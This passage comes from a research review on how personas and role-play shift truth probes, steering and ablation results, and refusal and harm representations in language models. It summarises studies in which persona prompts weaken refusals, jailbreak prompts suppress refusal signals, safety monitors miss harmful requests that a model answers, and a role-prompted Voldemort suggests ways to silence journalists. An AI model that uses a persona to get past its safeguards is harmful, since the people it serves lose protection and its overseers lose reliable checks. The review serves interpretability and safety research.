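Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows or believes. The speed of the changes supports this, and so does the finding that replaying someone else's conversation works about as well as holding one. The weights never change, so whatever the model learned about chakras in training is still there. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified how the reversal happens, that they tested few conversations, and that asking the question could alter the role.

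### Steering with opposite effects

A probe that reads a reply after it is written can't show what caused the reply. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction at the token just before the reply, to predict whether the factual answer was "Yes" or "No". Adding this direction to the activations in an empty context made Gemma more likely to say "Yes", as expected. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. On consciousness questions, it pushed answers the same way before and after the conversation.

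Developers who test a steering method on short prompts could therefore find that it does the opposite in some long conversations, even if it works as intended in others. The result doesn't show that the reversed scores caused Gemma's wrong answers, because the steering used a different direction at a different token than the scores did.

### Why did Darwin's beliefs barely move?

Both studies found that settled general facts remain mostly separable while a model plays a part. They differ on claims the character would make. Under a role prompt, beliefs from a character's era hardly moved towards "true", but the answers about chakras reversed.

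The content of the context is probably the most important difference, as it was between the Darwin prompt and the prompts in which Slocum and colleagues argued for false facts. In the chakras conversation, the model makes unusual claims about the subject the researchers then ask about.

The length of the dialogue is a weaker explanation. Opposite day reversed the original probe within three exchanges. Sturgeon and colleagues placed 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, which is also a long dialogue in character, but in Llama these had less effect than the role prompt. The answers were about a person's life, not disputed science.

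The experiments also asked different kinds of questions. "Do you experience qualia?" is about the speaker, so if the conversation has given the model the role of a conscious being, "Yes" is the correct answer for that character. Whether light travels through an aether doesn't depend on who is speaking. Part of the reversal in the consciousness conversation may therefore reflect a change in whom "you" refers to. This explanation doesn't apply to questions about chakras, which aren't about the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also chose questions they expected the model to answer differently as the conversation went on, while Sturgeon and colleagues averaged over every era belief on their lists, whether or not the model would have asserted it in character.

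The studies also read the representation at different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the last token of a claim in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read it in the model's own reply. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the claims are in the user's turn, it is unclear whether the model would make them itself.

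But token position can't explain the whole difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn. It is hard to judge how similar the two sets of results were, since the appendix they cite gives figures for a different check. A complete statement in the model's turn also differs somewhat from a one-word reply such as "Yes", which has no truth value until the network combines it with the question. A probe reading that token might be more sensitive to whether the reply fits the conversation.

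Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probes on questions and replies in a chat format, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues used bare sentences. This difference could explain why their results disagree. Including the opposite-day examples in the training doesn't explain the disagreement, because it made little difference to the conversation results.

The two studies used different models, and neither varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would have a model play Darwin and defend the aether for ten turns, then score the same era beliefs with both kinds of probe. For now, the best-supported explanation is that a role changes truth scores most when the model has already spoken in character about the subject, and much less when it has only a description of the character.

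### Context changes truth scores even when it is irrelevant

Surrounding text can affect a truth probe even without role-play. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested the effect of ordinary premises. In one example, the text either affirmed the premise that December falls in New York's winter or called it incorrect, and the probe scored the claim that New York's days are shortest in December. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

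A probe might be measuring any of several things. One is the model's prior view of a claim, which a premise shouldn't affect. Another is a conditional view, which takes whatever the text asserts as given. A third is a view that depends on the model's own judgement of the premise, so it should stay the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

The probes matched none of these exactly. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave claims an average probability of 0.78 after an affirmed premise that supported them, and 0.24 after one that contradicted them. When the text denied the premises instead, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. So the scores depended on what the text asserted, as they would under a conditional view. But unrelated premises, and even premises with every word replaced by random characters, typically moved this probe's output up or down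 about as much as relevant ones did. Training probes with premises present reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

In a second dataset, the claims described pictures that the model couldn't see. After the premise "Four children are playing in some water", the claim might be that the children are wet. Probes trained with premises classified up to 94% of these claims correctly, while guessing from the claims' wording alone gave only about 63%. The model had no facts about the pictures to remember from training, so most of this accuracy must come from what is true according to the text.

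Schouten and colleagues also found that a premise's position along the truth direction affects the claims that follow. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. This lowered the probability of claims the premises supported by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of claims they contradicted. Similarly, in role-play, assertions the model has already made in character might raise the scores of related claims. Nobody has tested this in the chakras conversation.

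Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026) measured how added text changes the truth direction itself in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model to begin one text supporting it and another refuting it, then subtracted the activations for the false text from those for the true text. The resulting directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle layers. Context that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the directions more than context that agreed with it.

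However, these angles don't depend on which statements are true. Relabelling a true statement as false would flip the difference both with and without context, so the angle between the two differences would stay the same. The results therefore show that context changes how a model represents supporting and refuting a claim, which isn't necessarily how it represents truth.

### Alice's opinion

Researchers have also tried to find a truth direction without labels, in the hope of avoiding human mistakes about what is true. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search. It takes a question with each of two opposite answers, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimize:

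loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time. The method assumes that few things inside a model besides its knowledge behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this assumption wrong in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether the text ends in the word "Banana", a probe could set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero, so the method would score this probe as highly as one that perfectly detects truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe.

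Training a probe without labels often picks out a different feature from the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Several unsupervised methods produced probes that distinguished the two words, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Likewise, when the prompt included a random opinion from an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

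In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was right about every text except those about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

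These results don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes in the review experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. In all of their experiments, a logistic regression trained with correct labels worked well, so the truth was still readable. They argue more broadly that predicting internet text requires a model to track what different people and groups believe. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a method that searches only for consistency can't distinguish the two.

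Lampinen and colleagues also used contrast-consistent search to train probes on Gemma without labels. They kept only the probes that classified general facts well in a short prompt. After the long conversations, these probes often did worse than chance even on general facts, which the probe trained with labels could still separate into true and false.

### Do labels solve the problem?

Labels help, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that labels can't remove the ambiguity about what a probe detects. Researchers can only label claims whose truth they are sure of. On such claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks, being acceptable to scientists, or being believed by some particular person. A probe that detects any of these properties will do well on the test set. More varied data can rule out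 some of them, but separating truth from the rest would require unsettled claims, which researchers can't label.

They also question whether a probe's output measures how confident the model is. Training minimizes the probe's own prediction errors, so the probe may output a probability of 70% even if the model represents nothing that corresponds to a 70% chance. Rewording the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because every prompt, and even the absence of one, is a context to which the model responds. A probe reading from the default assistant therefore comes from one context among others.

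Models may still represent truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers take this hypothesis seriously because tracking truth is useful for many tasks and there is good evidence that models represent colours and directions in space.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that a universal truth probe is logically impossible. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Any truth probe, however it works, will mislabel the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs "true", the sentence is false, and if it outputs "false", the sentence is true.

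Jansma tested a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. It classified 94% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores for sentences about its own output were erratic. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem. Jansma describes the experiment as a toy example.

One possible reply is to use degrees of truth. If "This sentence is not true" has a truth value of x, it should also have a value of 1 − x, and x = 0.5 satisfies both. Jansma answers that the paradox returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", which is true if its score is below 0.5 and false otherwise. The graded approach avoids the paradox only by excluding sentences that make sharp claims about scores.

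A better reply is that the argument is correct but applies only to certain sentences about the probe itself. Every probe must get some of these wrong, just as a person can't correctly answer yes or no when asked whether they will answer "no" to this question. The argument gives no reason to expect errors about the Sun, the aether or chakras. Tarski avoided the problem by defining truth for one language in a separate, richer one, and researchers can similarly restrict a probe to sentences that don't mention it. The probe may instead fail in conversations because it learned a property other than truth.

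### Four properties that usually coincide

At least four such properties are relevant to role-play. A claim may be true, it may be true according to the surrounding text, it may be what the current speaker would say, or it may simply be a likely continuation. These examples show how they come apart:

| Claim and context | True | True according to the text | What the speaker would say | Likely text here |
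|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", no role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The children are wet", after a description of an unseen picture of children in water | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes", when asked on opposite day if the Earth is larger than the Sun | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The aether transmits light", from Darwin, when asked about his breakfast | No | Not stated | Yes | No |

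Researchers train most truth probes on examples like the one in the first row, so they can't tell from those examples which of the four properties a probe has learned. Sturgeon and colleagues can partly rule out the third property, because their truth direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for a character's beliefs.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests, each of which separates truth from another property that a probe might track instead. The likelihood test showed the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples of such answers, which made another false answer the more probable continuation. The belief test used a system prompt to give the model a persona, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The obedience test required the model to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared the correct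 answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the correct format, "[11]". Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test.

By the end of the chakras conversation, the text, the speaker's apparent views and the most likely reply all favour the same false answers. The refitted probe can't be tracking the likely reply in every case, or it would have failed on opposite day. But it was never trained on conversations in which the model had asserted the false answer in earnest for several turns, so we can't tell from the reversed margin which of the three it was tracking.

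## Do the relevant representations still guide what the model does?

In the chakras conversation, Gemma's answers and its factuality scores reversed together. The model may have answered wrongly because it represented the wrong answers as factual, but a probe can't establish this. A car's speedometer predicts well how far the car will travel in the next minute, yet disconnecting it doesn't slow the car. Similarly, the persona prompt might change both the factuality scores and the answers, while the answers come from some other part of the computation. In that case, correcting how a model in role represents factuality wouldn't make it honest.

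### How to test whether a model uses a representation

Ablation removes a direction from the activations. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction scaled to length 1, the rule is:

new h = h − (h·v) v

Suppose a token had only two activations, h = (5, 0), and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v is 3, so the rule subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has a dot product of 0 with v. The same is true of any other list of activations after the rule is applied, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell statements apart unless one of them writes the information back.

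Researchers can then work out how much of a persona's effect the direction carried. Suppose that a model assents to 5% of a set of falsehoods without a persona and to 65% with one, and that ablation lowers the second figure to 59%:

share carried = (65 − 59) / (65 − 5) = 6 / 60 = 10%

The other 54 points don't depend on the direction. Even the 10% figure needs to be checked, because ablation can also change a model's answers when it has no persona. If ablation lowered assent without the persona from 5% to 2%, the persona would still add 57 points, so ablation would have removed only 3 of the original 60.

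Ablation tests whether the network needs a direction, while steering tests whether the network responds to it. The two tests can give different results when a network carries the same information along several directions, because pushing along one of them may change the answer even though removing it has no effect on it. Activation patching, which Campbell and colleagues used on lying models, tests a location rather than a direction. It copies everything stored at that location, so researchers need further comparisons to find out which part mattered.

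Steering can also mislead about what a direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimized these vectors to produce these effects, so a truth direction taken from a probe may not have this problem. Still, if steering along a "truth" direction changes the output, that doesn't prove it did so by changing what the model represents as true.

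### A scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in the 20 November forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, used ablation on an anti-factual persona. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) spoke as a European scholar living in 1500, and Ghosh tested them on falsehoods that people believed at that time. The persona raised the share of these falsehoods that the models affirmed from 3–6% to 41–89%, depending on the model, and moved their truth scores for them towards "true".

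Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. In a model that had gone from affirming 5% of the falsehoods to affirming 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave it affirming about 57%.

Ghosh also tested a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's scores correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Strong correlations are easy to get at this position because the network has largely chosen its answer, and many directions will reflect that choice, including some that may not influence the words that follow. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and in tests with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

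Ghosh concludes that the persona changes some other feature at the answer position, and that this feature produces the false answers. It could be the direction Sturgeon and colleagues found for an era's beliefs, which was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Ablating the truth direction would leave the era direction intact, so the model could still use it to answer as a scholar of 1500 would. Ablating the era direction would test this.

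Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. A network could use information about truth in a way that no single direction captures.

The effect may also be small because the model carries the relevant information along several directions and the probe found only some of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found this kind of redundancy in factual recall. Models recall a fact through several paths, and making a model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Their experiments didn't involve personas, but they show why removing one component may have little effect even when the model uses it.

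A small ablation effect under a persona is also hard to interpret without the same measurement in the default assistant. If ablating the direction barely changes the assistant's answers to factual questions, the model never relied much on it, and the persona hasn't reduced that reliance. If ablation changes those answers a lot, the persona has made the model answer in a way that depends less on the direction. Earlier results don't settle which is the case. Marks and Tegmark steered models without a role, which doesn't show that those models need the truth direction. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the direction, and their result suggests only that it keeps some influence when the model is instructed to lie.

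### The persona's influence is spread across the prompt

An ablation can also fail because it covers too few tokens. If an experimenter removes the persona's representation at only one token, the model can still use the role prompt when it processes the other tokens.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, examined this in three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts combined a persona with a task, such as Karl Marx writing a haiku about Monday mornings. Xu recorded the activations for four versions of each prompt: with the persona, with the task, with both, and with neutral substitutes for both (the neutral persona was "a thoughtful person"). If the two parts simply add up, the activations for the full prompt should be close to this prediction:

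predicted h = h(neutral) + [h(persona only) − h(neutral)] + [h(task only) − h(neutral)]

To test the prediction, Xu replaced the real activations with it at the last token of the prompt, or at one of the first two tokens of the answer. Xu then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. At the last prompt token of Gemma-2-2B, the prediction worked well in the earlier layers but poorly in the later ones. The median divergence rose steadily from 0.0004 in layer 6 to 0.033 in layer 10 and 1.371 in layer 18.

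The good fit in the earlier layers is less impressive than it seems. The later layers can still read the persona from the prompt, so even a bad substitute at one token might do little harm. Xu's own check on the model's text points this way. For eight detailed personas, such as an engineer and a doctor, Xu listed typical expressions ("single point of failure" for the engineer) and counted the answers that contained at least one:

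| Condition | Answers with a typical expression |
|---|---|
| Normal persona prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Predicted activations substituted at the last prompt token | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect did no more damage than substituting the prediction, so the check shows that this one token isn't needed but can't show that the prediction is accurate. The persona almost disappeared from the answers only when its text was not in the prompt.

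Xu also tried the reverse, giving the model a prompt that described only a thoughtful person and inserting, at the last token, activations from a run with the full persona. This made the next ten tokens only slightly more like those of the persona, lowering the median KL divergence from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting the predicted activations at several layers at once worked no better. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had more success with averaged role vectors in Qwen, but little in Llama. Whether a vector can replace a description of the persona seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on how many tokens receive the vector.

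In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain patched activations to find out how a persona affects a model's reasoning on an objective task. In the early layers, components that process each token separately turned the persona's tokens into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the output. If this account is right, removing the persona's influence means intervening on its tokens or on the attention that uses their representations.

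### Do different personas share a representation of preference?

Personas also differ in their preferences. A mathematician would rather prove a theorem than write a romantic comedy, and a villain would rather cause harm than help with homework. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) examines whether personas share one internal signal for such preferences or each have their own, in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

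They gave the default Assistant pairs of tasks and had it choose which one to complete. The tasks included competition mathematics, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, such that the model tended to choose the task with the higher utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that closes the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics absent from its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the preference probe was probably detecting more than a task's subject.

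In Gemma, researchers applied the Assistant's probe unchanged to six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences, and a villain who enjoys cruelty. The villain is the most informative test because its utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (r = −0.15). The probe's scores still correlated positively with the villain's utilities (r = 0.24), which should not happen if the probe only detected what the Assistant would like. Probes trained on the other personas transferred too. In all 42 combinations of training and test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

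However, the sharing is only partial. When a probe was trained on one persona and tested on another, neither of them the Assistant, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. A frozen probe's predictions therefore still mostly reflect the original persona's preferences, and reflect the current persona's to a lesser extent.

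### Strong steering and almost no effect from ablation

To test whether the direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, this moved the Assistant's probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They had fitted the direction only to the Assistant's choices, but it moved the average probability across the six personas from about 5% to 95%.

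When the researchers pushed the model along this direction to favour a harmless task, the villain chose that task against its instructions. This suggests that the push did not simply make the model obey its persona prompt more strictly. In open-ended answers, the same push amplified whichever character was active. A judge model's rating of how evil the villain sounded rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to represent how favourable something is from the current character's point of view, so its effect depends on the persona.

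Ablating the direction had much less effect than steering with it. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23, where steering had the most effect. They suggest that other directions also carry the information needed to choose. After the ablation, a newly trained probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the original, though it generalized poorly to new topics. The new probe's direction also tracked the preferences of different personas nearly as well as the first.

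In the control for the ablation, removing a random direction changed more choices, up to about a quarter. This is puzzling because one random direction among 5,376 dimensions should rarely matter much. Gilg and colleagues suggest that random directions may overlap with ones the model uses. Until someone explains this result, the 98% to 99% figure is uncertain evidence about how the model normally chooses.

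In Gemma, steering along one direction could control nearly every choice, even though the model didn't need that direction. For the scholar of 1500, this means that Ghosh's small ablation effect doesn't show that the truth direction has no influence on a model in role. Successful steering wouldn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction either, because strong steering may produce activations that no normal prompt would.

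Gilg and colleagues used patching to find which layers affect the model's choice. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Patching all layers together reversed 57% of the choices. When they patched one layer at a time, most of the effect came from layers 28 to 34, and patches from layer 35 onwards did almost nothing. A probe could still read the preference accurately in those later layers, even though the network had stopped using that position to make the choice.

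The patched token apparently carried information about both which task to choose and whether to choose the first or the second. When the receiving prompt contained the same tasks, patching it reversed about 84% of choices in a smaller sample. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, patching still reversed about 31%.

### How far the preference result extends

Steering worked only in Gemma. In Qwen, the probe predicted preferences even more accurately, but steering changed the probability of a choice by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma at comparable strengths. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and steering at a single layer may work less well in such models. Even so, the Qwen result is a clear example of an accurate probe whose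 direction the researchers could not use to control behaviour.

Personas fine-tuned into the weights gave mixed results. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer between the sadist's preference probe and the Assistant's (r = −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other). This might mean that fine-tuning creates a separate representation of preference. But they had measured the transfer between prompted personas in Gemma, so the difference could also come from the change of model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant did beat the comparison for all 11 fine-tuned characters tested, most of them built with Open Character Training.

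The preference direction also overlaps with truth. Although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks, it scored true statements higher than false ones under the default Assistant, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. When a prompt gave the model the persona of a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.8 standard deviations higher on average. A direction that appears to represent truth in the default Assistant may therefore partly represent approval, which a persona can redirect without changing the factual information in the model. This overlap could help explain why some truth scores change with the persona, but Gilg and colleagues didn't test whether standard truth probes also detect the preference signal.

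### Does a persona that refuses less still recognize harm?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some personas weaken those refusals. The model might no longer represent such a request as harmful, or it might still represent it as harmful but answer anyway.

The fine-tuned sadist chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, so it must still distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones internally in some way. When Gemma was prompted to play a villain, its evaluation of harm reversed. Gilg and colleagues wrote a harmful or a harmless reply into the model's turn and measured the preference probe's score at the end of the reply. Under the Assistant persona, harmful replies scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones on the same topic. Under the villain, they scored 1.2 points higher. The reversal appeared only in Gemma's own turn. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen,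 the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

The preference probe measures what a character favours, so it can't show whether the model also has a separate representation of harm. Research on refusals addresses this more directly. An early study, *Who's asking?* (2024), examined how personas attributed to the user, rather than the model, affect refusals. Even when a model refused, the researchers could usually find the withheld information in its early layers, so they inferred that the safeguards act in later layers than the ones that encode the content.

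Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognizing harm from refusing by reading the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first position, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the second, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that it accepted lay near harmless ones. They therefore took a direction for harmfulness from the first position and a direction for refusal from the second.

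Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions differ. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction influences how the model judges a request, whereas the refusal direction mostly influences whether the model refuses it.

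Zhao and colleagues also examined prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These generally suppressed the refusal signal, but with some of them the harmfulness signal remained strong. The harmfulness signal also persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. A persona could weaken refusals in the same way, if the model still represented a request as harmful but that representation no longer determined whether it refused. Zhao and colleagues did not test personas specifically, though, and they found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, so a single probe could miss some kinds of harm.

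Later work supports the separation between harm and refusal but suggests that the harm signal may not always survive. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) also describes the two as separable but finds that some attacks suppress both. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that the harm signal was much weaker for harmful requests that a model answered than for those it refused.

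Both explanations therefore remain open for personas. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers under hostile personas by keeping the activations near the Assistant, but this doesn't show whether the model recognized harm better or acted on the same recognition more often. Researchers could distinguish these by presenting identical requests with and without a persona, measuring the harm and refusal signals separately, and then restoring each signal in turn. If the persona had left the harm signal unchanged and restoring only the refusal signal brought back the refusals, the persona would have changed how the model responds to harm, not whether it recognizes it.

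## How consistent is a model's behaviour when it plays a role?

Probing, steering and ablation all require access to a model's activations, which most outside researchers don't have for closed models such as Claude. They can only question a model while it plays a role and compare its answers. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model may answer that it is Voldemort when asked who it is, and keep doing so when a user asks it to drop the act. It may act on Voldemort's values by helping with something cruel. It may also portray much the same Voldemort in a questionnaire, a story and a game. Models often do some of these things without the others.

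### Four versions of Voldemort

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *Personascope*, a panel of 30 test items, to measure how deeply a model adopts a persona and how far the persona changes its behaviour. Each item has one or more prompts and a rubric. A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorts the answers into categories, and the item's score is the share of repeated runs whose answers fall into the target category.

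Persona-adoption depth, scored from 0 to 1, combines five measures of identity, including how often the model gives the persona's name and whether it stays in role when asked to speak as the underlying language model. Value drift, also scored from 0 to 1, combines six measures. Five concern harmful requests and questions about values, and the sixth tests whether the character claims knowledge it couldn't have, such as Voldemort knowing a modern programming language.

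Berczi and colleagues created Voldemort in GPT-4.1 in four ways. All four versions introduced themselves almost identically, but they differed when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists:

| Method | Answer about journalists | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the context | Refuses | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with special tags to activate the persona | Suggests restrictive media laws and national-security charges | 0.59 | 0.09 |
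| Ordinary fine-tuning | Suggests finding compromising secrets | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | Suggests, in Voldemort's voice, turning the public against them | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A single striking answer can be a poor guide to a model's overall behaviour. The version activated by tags gave harmful advice about journalists, but its value drift over the whole panel was as low as that of the version that refused. The scores depend little on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four versions, depth changed by at most 0.01 and the largest change in value drift was from 0.64 to 0.58.

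Surprisingly, a short system prompt produced the deepest role, even though role-prompted models defended their character's beliefs less often than any others in the challenge tests by Sturgeon and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The Voldemort prompt tells the model to answer all later questions in character, so a model that stays in role when the user asks it to stop may only be following the system prompt over the user. A commenter on the post was also sceptical, citing earlier work in which prompting and fine-tuning differed a lot on adversarial prompts.

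The instruction to stay in character also accounts for most of the value drift. Four prompts with this instruction gave a drift of 0.56 to 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone gave a drift of only 0.18, although the depth was still 0.85.

### Deep roles without harmful values

Models deeply adopted the benign control persona, Marie Curie, with almost no value drift. Taking on a persona therefore doesn't by itself make a model harmful. But value drift mostly measures movement towards harm, so it would miss changes in the model's harmless preferences.

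Some less benign personas also affected identity more than behaviour. Berczi and colleagues tested Thor, a persona first seen in models with emergent misalignment, by giving one of those models a prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor in all eight runs but refused all 40 harmful requests. The persona's depth was only 0.51, because the model soon went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

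Berczi and colleagues found no combination of model, persona and method that had low depth and high value drift. They read this as "no behaviour change without identity adoption", but every combination in their data was an attempt to create a persona. A misaligned model that gives harmful advice under its own name might have low depth and high value drift.

Depth under a system prompt differed widely between models, at 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright, but it more often answered them as an AI assistant. Its prompted personas were shallow for all four characters tested, including Curie, so a reluctance to play villains can't fully explain this. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes the assistant persona harder to displace.

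### How wording changes the result

Several of Berczi and colleagues' early findings weakened or disappeared when they replaced leading questions with open ones:

| Item | Leading question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| "Subordinate aide" item, fine-tuned model with tags | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort rationalizes claims that don't fit his world | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Model with a tag-activated persona acknowledges playing a part | 0.95 | 0.45 |

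A leading question suggests an explanation, and a model trained to be agreeable often accepts it. This can make a role look deeper, as with the rationalizations, or shallower, as when a question prompts the model to say that it is acting. The main Personascope scores use the open versions of the questions. Most are based on eight runs per prompt, and the published confidence intervals don't include the variation from rewording.

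To measure a persona's effect, researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when only the prompt's wording changes. In an early large study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, from "dentist" to "person of atheism belief", and 30 control prompts, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona and its worst, a person with a fascist ideology. The scores can't show whether that persona made the model worse at retrieving the facts or led it to imitate the answers such a person would give.

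Small changes in a persona's name also affected how often a model refused. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" but only 3.00% as an "african-american person". The two descriptions are so close in meaning that the gap probably reflects how the model reacts to particular words more than how it plays the two roles.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a related question in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one attribute of a persona at a time and measured the effect on a choice between two answers, A and B:

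persona effect = log odds of A (with one value of the attribute) − log odds of A (with another value)

If a risk-tolerant persona makes answer A three times as likely as answer B, and a cautious one makes them equally likely, the effect is the difference in log odds, ln 3 − ln 1, or about 1.1. Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested reworded prompts in six models. In all six, effects measured under the old wording predicted effects under the new wording less well than a relationship fitted to answers under the new wording did. Predictions often worsened less when only the examples in the prompt changed. A persona's measured effect therefore depends partly on the prompt used to express it.

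### One persona, several tasks

A model can also be consistent within one kind of task but not across several. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or political stance. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted for one or more turns. GPT-4o labelled the traits that appeared in the open-ended texts, and the researchers measured how scattered the labels were:

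entropy = −[sum over labels of P(x) · log P(x)] / log n

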